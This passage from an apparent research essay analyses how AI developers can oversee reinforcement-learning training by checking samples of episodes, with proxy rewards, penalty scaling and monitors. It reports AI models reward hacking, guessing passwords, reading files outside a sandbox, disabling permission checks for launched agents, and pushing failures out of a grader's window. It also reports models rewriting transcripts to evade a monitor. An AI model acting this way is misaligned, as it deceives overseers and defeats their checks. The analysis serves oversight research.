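| Proxy | Qwen3-8B | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt as the expert, no updates | 8% | 39% |
| Prompt updated with expert feedback | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
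| Fine-tuned on expert feedback, fewer judgements | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on expert feedback, more judgements | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Updating the prompt (a form of in-context learning that leaves the model's parameters unchanged) clearly improved Qwen3-8B's proxy but not Haiku 4.5's. Later updates brought little further improvement for either model. Most of the expert judgements in these runs went into choosing between prompts and watching for over-optimisation, so monitoring can take up much of a small budget.

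Fine-tuning worked much better. The expert's written reasons were important, since a Qwen3-8B proxy trained only on the expert's scores over-optimised within 200 steps of every update. An overseer that builds a decomposition tree already has similar reasons, because the leaves' answers explain the verdict. Training the proxy on the final score alone would probably be a mistake.

Based on the training settings, the expert judged 4.7% of episodes in the cheapest fine-tuning runs with Qwen3-8B, where each update used 1,500 new judgements for 32,000 episodes (500 steps of 64). The share was the same in the cheaper Haiku 4.5 setting. These figures exclude an initial batch of 3,000 judgements, which would raise the share more in a short training run.

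For run A with three votes per subcall, checking 5% of episodes would add 0.28 units of compute per episode, and a proxy that reads every run end to end would add another 0.26. Total compute would then be about 1.5 times that of training alone, compared with 6.6 times for checking every episode. Many developers would accept that trade if the policy still achieved 80% to 100% of the improvement.

The result may not carry over to runs like run A. The outputs were only about 1,000 words long, far shorter than run A, and a proxy that reads a long run in one go may miss the problems that the tree is meant to find. The expert was a language model, and Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. The expert also scored general quality, which a proxy can often judge roughly, rather than whether an agent broke a rule at one step out of hundreds.

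The timing of the updates matters because over-optimisation was hard to reverse. Ye and Benton restarted Qwen3-8B from its original state with proxies from different stages of training. The proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the full improvement, but the one from the first round, which had seen only the untrained policy's stories, did not. A developer could therefore do better by restarting than by continuing with a damaged policy, but would have to run the episodes again.

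How well the proxy agreed with the expert did not reliably predict over-optimisation. Among similar proxies, those that agreed more closely with the expert usually trained better policies. But in some later rounds, the expert's scores fell even though they were still positively correlated with the proxy's. An overseer should therefore keep checking the policy's actual results, not just the proxy's accuracy.

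Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied the same kind of process over four rounds with much smaller models, using a 7-billion-parameter judge instead of people. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but a little remained at the end under every setting they tried, and most methods gained little after the third round. Training each new proxy on the judgements from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy each round was again the safest choice, because policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

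### Choosing which episodes to check

The calculations so far assume that the overseer is equally likely to check every episode. If it knows where the proxy is likely to be wrong, it can check those episodes more often and divide each correction by that episode's chance of being checked. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the best chance is proportional to the square root of the proxy's expected squared error on the item, except that the most doubtful items are always checked.

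Checking some episodes more often than others may save only a little compute. Suppose the proxy's squared error is 0.045 on half of the episodes and 0.005 on the other half, so the average is still 0.025. With three votes per subcall, the overseer should check 19% of the episodes with the larger error and 6% of the rest. This lowers total compute from 44% to 40% of what full checking takes. The saving is larger if a few episodes account for most of the proxy's errors.

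Experiments on selecting the sample have had mixed results. The questions CARE chose worked far better than random ones, although part of the advantage came from discarding unreliable votes. In the 2017 experiments, choosing clips on which several predictors disagreed made performance worse on some tasks. Pham and colleagues gained little from varying the weights between examples. Ye and Benton tried selecting the outputs on which the proxy's scores varied most, and even those on which its scores differed most from the expert's, but neither method produced a better proxy than random selection.

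An overseer that selects which episodes to check also depends on its own estimate of where the proxy fails. Even episodes on which the proxy seems reliable therefore need some chance of a full check, as in the two-threshold method of Kiyani and colleagues. That chance can't be very small, because an episode with a 1% chance of being checked receives a correction 100 times the size of the proxy's error if it is checked.

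## Can a sample of episodes catch rare, serious failures?

Checking a sample of episodes can be enough to improve average behaviour, because common mistakes appear in the sample often. If the policy makes some kind of mistake in 5% of its episodes, a thousand random checks will include about 50 examples. An overseer may also want to find much rarer and more serious failures, such as the policy breaking out of its sandbox. A failure that happens once in 10,000 episodes barely changes the average reward, so the overseer can know the average accurately without knowing that the failure exists.

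### How many failures go unnoticed

Suppose the overseer checks a random share q of all episodes, and the check recognises a bad episode with probability s. The overseer then catches each bad episode with probability qs. If q is 1% and s is 70%, it catches one in 143 on average. The chance of catching at least one of n bad episodes is

1 − (1 − qs)ⁿ,

which doesn't reach 95% until n is 427.

The length of training affects the share of episodes the overseer must check only by changing the number of bad episodes. The table shows the share needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one bad episode, and the resulting oversight share φ for the basic tree, which has a cost ratio of 1.9.

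| Bad episodes in all of training | Share to check | φ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.43% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 4.2% | 7% |
| 10 | 37% | 41% |
| 3 | 90% | 63% |

With only one or two bad episodes, even a check of everything falls short of 95%, because the check misses 30% of them.

A clean sample can't rule out rare failures. If 10,000 randomly chosen episodes all pass a perfect check, the true rate of bad episodes is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence (roughly three divided by the number of checks). A training run of a million episodes could still contain about 300 bad ones. If the check recognises only 70% of bad episodes, the limit rises to about 0.043%. This assumes that the misses are random. If the leaves always miss one kind of failure, clean results are no evidence about that kind.

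Most flags will also be false. If one episode in 10,000 is bad, and the check flags 70% of bad episodes and 1% of sound ones, 10,000 checks will produce on average about 100 false alarms and 0.7 correct flags.

A single catch can still be very valuable if it leads the developer to a cause. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that manual review early in training found some computer-use tasks that began at a login screen without giving the model a password. Training was rewarding attempts that guessed one. Anthropic then audited every computer-use environment in the training mix. About half of them rewarded cheating or left room for it, and Anthropic removed these from future runs until it could improve them.

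Small samples are good at finding common faults. In an April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the reward code access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes. A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, argues that an audit of 100 random samples would probably have revealed the error if the auditor knew to look for it. At a rate of 8%, 100 random episodes would include at least one affected episode about 99.98% of the time.

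### Larger penalties for rarer checks

An overseer that catches few violations could punish each one more severely. The argument goes back to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime. If offenders respond to the expected penalty, a larger fine can make up for a lower chance of detection.

Let D be the expected penalty that makes a violation unattractive to the policy, and p the probability of catching it. If the overseer sets the penalty for a caught violation at D/p, the expected penalty is p × D/p = D, whatever p is. If p is 0.7% and D is 1, the penalty for a caught violation is about 143.

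This works less well in reinforcement learning than in the theory. The rare penalties add the same kind of noise as the enlarged corrections to a proxy reward, and developers often clip extreme rewards to keep training stable. If the developer clips this penalty at 10, its expected value falls from 1 to 0.07, so a violation that gains the policy 0.1 becomes worthwhile.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation imposes a similar limit. In a group of eight attempts, none can score more than √7, or about 2.6, standard deviations below the average. A penalty of 143 therefore has about the same effect as a penalty of 20. Suppose that half the attempts in a typical group succeed, so a success scores +1 after the division, and that an uncaught cheat counts as a success. By a rough calculation, cheating then pays unless the overseer catches it at least

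1/(1 + √7) ≈ 27%

of the time. With a check that recognises 70% of bad episodes, the overseer would have to check 39% of all episodes.

Training penalties also differ from fines in their timing. The threat of a fine can deter a person who has never paid one, but reinforcement learning changes a policy only through the rewards it receives. Until the first penalty, training rewards every successful violation, and when p is 0.7%, an average of 142 violations succeed before one is caught. The problem partly corrects itself, because the overseer catches a violation sooner as it becomes more common. If a training step has 512 episodes and 1% of them contain the violation, the overseer catches one about every 28 steps. Scaled penalties could therefore restrain a frequent behaviour, if the training method applies them at full size, but they do little about a failure that happens only a few times.

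Language models might be a partial exception, because they can reason about how they will be graded. Anthropic found in the September 2026 card that most long programming episodes at the start of Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning contained such reasoning, even when the prompt didn't mention grading. Telling such a model in the prompt that there will be random checks might deter it before it receives any penalty. This is speculative, and the same reasoning could help the model guess which episodes the overseer is unlikely to check.

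Scaling up the penalty also raises the penalty on honest runs that the check flags by mistake. If the check always mistakes a certain kind of honest run for a violation, an overseer that checks 1% of episodes imposes an expected penalty of 1.43 on each such run, more than on a real violation.

### When late detection is acceptable

Late detection is acceptable if the developer can tolerate all the failures that happen in the meantime. Paul Christiano states this condition in *Low Stakes Alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

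In his formal version, let B be the most damage that one decision can do, k the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned model, on the order of

B·k·√T.

The loss per decision then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so it becomes small if the system runs long enough. The bound is useful only if B·k, the damage that can happen before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

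Christiano argues that ordinary online training would meet this goal if the reward were right on average. Such a bound is provable for simple (convex) problems, but his argument for neural networks is heuristic. Corrected rewards from a random sample are right on average, so sampling suits the low-stakes case.

But sampling also lengthens the delay before the overseer catches a new kind of failure. If it checks every episode, it catches the failure after 1.4 occurrences on average, compared with 143 if it checks a 1% sample. The longer delay hardly matters if each failure only wastes an episode. If a single failure could do irreparable harm, the overseer would have to check actions before they took effect, because even checking every finished episode would be too late.

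Training episodes usually run in a sandbox, which keeps the stakes low, but sandboxes can fail. In one of thousands of test trials run by an outside partner, Fable 5.1 exploited a vulnerability and read files outside its sandbox. The partner then searched older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing. Nobody was harmed, and Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. The company has been less willing to rely on late detection where it sees more risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to monitor them, and kept some paused until people could review them.

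A failure that goes unnoticed in training can also cause harm later, because the policy can learn from it. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on computer tasks where it faced a login screen but was given no password, the model tried to guess the credentials every time. Earlier Claude models did too, so the faulty tasks in Mythos 5.1's own training can't be the only cause.

A low-stakes setting can still be unsafe. Christiano imagines a world in which every big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still gradually do enormous harm there if people couldn't understand what the systems were doing.

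### Random and guided sampling

The overseer can catch far more failures by using a warning sign that takes little compute to choose which episodes to check. Suppose a classifier reads every episode and flags 1% of them, and that it always flags one kind of failure and never flags another. The table shows how often each kind must occur for the overseer to have a 95% chance of catching it, assuming a full check detects 70% of failures.

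| Episodes that get the full check | Kind that the classifier flags | Kind that it never flags |
|---|---|---|
| A random 1% | 427 | 427 |
| All flagged episodes | 3 | Never caught |
| 80% of flagged episodes and a random 0.2% of the rest | 4 | 2,139 |

If the overseer picks a fifth of its checks at random, it will find the first failure of the flagged kind almost as soon as it would otherwise, and it will have at least some chance of finding the unflagged kind.

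The classifier takes compute too. If it is an end-to-end check by a model of the policy's size, it has a cost ratio of 0.26 for run A, far more than the trees for the flagged 1%. With the same total compute, the overseer could build trees for a random 15% of episodes, and any kind of failure would need to occur only about 28 times for the sample to be likely to catch it. Guidance is therefore most attractive when checking for the sign takes very little compute, as with a probe on the policy's internal state.

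Anthropic used such signs on Mythos Preview's training transcripts. According to *Section 4b*, an outsider's summary of part of the model's system card, a program periodically sampled transcripts and flagged those with unusually strong internal activity (99th percentile) for concepts such as deception and reward hacking. It then grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered for concerning behaviour. This can detect things the model doesn't write down, but it depends on someone choosing the right concepts.

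The April risk update describes a test of part of Anthropic's training monitor on realistic examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is graded. The monitor detected about 90% of the hacks often enough that Anthropic would have rated them a severe issue if they had appeared in training. It was unreliable on hacks that look like ordinary work, such as completing only the graded part of a task or stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepts it.

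Anthropic also had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of detected hacks to make them less noticeable. One rewrite brought no hack below the threshold for a severe issue, but repeated rewrites with feedback from the monitor brought about 40% of them below it. Anthropic considers the test with repeated rewrites unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against these monitors.

That reassurance does not apply if the overseer uses the warning sign to choose which episodes receive the check that sets the reward. Violations without the sign would keep their reward, so training would favour them. A model can also exploit such gaps after training. Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a grader that received only the last 400 kilobytes of a work session. Opus 4.8 concluded that the grader had wrongly rejected its work, and set out to produce enough clean test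 output to push the reported failures out of that window.

### Oversight at the agent's request

The agent's policy can also provide the warning sign. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) analyses an agent that chooses at each step whether to act alone or ask, while a human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The human can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human chooses to oversee.

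The paper's first theorem covers games in which one function tracks both players' incentives, so that a player who changes policy gains exactly as much as the function rises. It also assumes that this function captures any benefit the human gets from extra questions. Under these conditions, if the agent gains by acting alone at some point instead of asking, the change cannot make the human worse off. Giving both players the same reward is the simplest way to meet the conditions, but it makes the theorem almost trivial.

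The second theorem uses a shared reward that deducts points for every unsafe action, every question and every act of oversight. If some pair of policies is completely safe, the safe pair with the least oversight is an equilibrium among safe pairs, meaning that neither player alone can reduce oversight without risking an unsafe action. A third theorem bounds the loss on the agent's original task. If each correction loses at most ε in value, the total loss is at most ε/(1−γ), where γ is the weight on each future step relative to the one before. For a γ of 0.99, the bound is 100ε.

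So selective oversight can be completely safe in principle, but the second theorem considers only safe policies. Without that restriction, the penalty for unsafe actions has to be large enough to make unsafe policies unattractive, and rarer dangers need larger penalties. In Overman and Bayati's experiment on a simple grid, the combined penalty for asking and overseeing was 0.2 points, and the penalty for an unsafe action was 50. With those penalties, skipping oversight gives a better average score wherever the risk is below 0.4%. To make oversight worthwhile at a risk of 1 in 10,000, the penalty for an unsafe action would have to exceed 2,000 points.

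They also trained two language models, each with 30 billion parameters, to play the agent and the human in simulated office and household tasks. The trained agent asked the human at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. If 1% of all steps were risky, an overseer that answered every request would review about 4.9% of the steps and see nearly all the risky ones. A random sample of the same size would include, on average, about 4.9% of the risky steps.

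However, the human can do nothing unless the agent asks, so the scheme relies on a cooperative agent. The training reward also counted every violation, whether or not the human was overseeing. An overseer that checks a sample of real episodes doesn't have a complete record of violations, so it would need another way to teach the agent when to ask.

### What Anthropic has published about its reviews

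For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from much of the training process. Tools based on Claude Opus 4.7 summarised them recursively, much like the book-summarising tree, and scored every summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Researchers reviewed summaries and related transcripts throughout training. So some form of decomposed reading is already practical at this scale, at least for monitoring. Anthropic does not give the total number of episodes alongside the sample size, so the share it reviewed is unknown.

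In roughly one in 1,000 training episodes, Opus 4.8 considered how to please a grader by doing something other than what the task asked for. A random sample of 300,000 episodes would contain about 300 of these. If some other failure never appeared in that sample, we could be 95% confident that its rate was below 0.001%, provided that the summaries never hid it. But Anthropic also found signs of similar unwritten reasoning in the model's internal state, which reading transcripts would not reveal.

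For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic sampled episodes at every training step and screened them with automated classifiers, but it did not say how many episodes it sampled or what share of all episodes they were. In a large family of programming environments, the model earned reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts to cheat were far more common, occurring in 20% to 28% of episodes across the recent models Anthropic compared. At the 0.06% rate, a 95% chance of finding at least one rewarded cheat would require checking about 5,000 random episodes, even with a perfect check.

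Anthropic's automated monitoring of its own use of its models has detected much rarer behaviour. In fewer than 0.001% of completions, for instance, Fable 5.1 wrote scripts to launch other agents with their permission checks turned off. An overseer that checked a random 1% of completions and recognised 70% of the cases in that sample would catch, on average, at most one case per 14 million completions. Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of test sessions to characterise well, and considers this an inherent limitation of behavioural evaluations.
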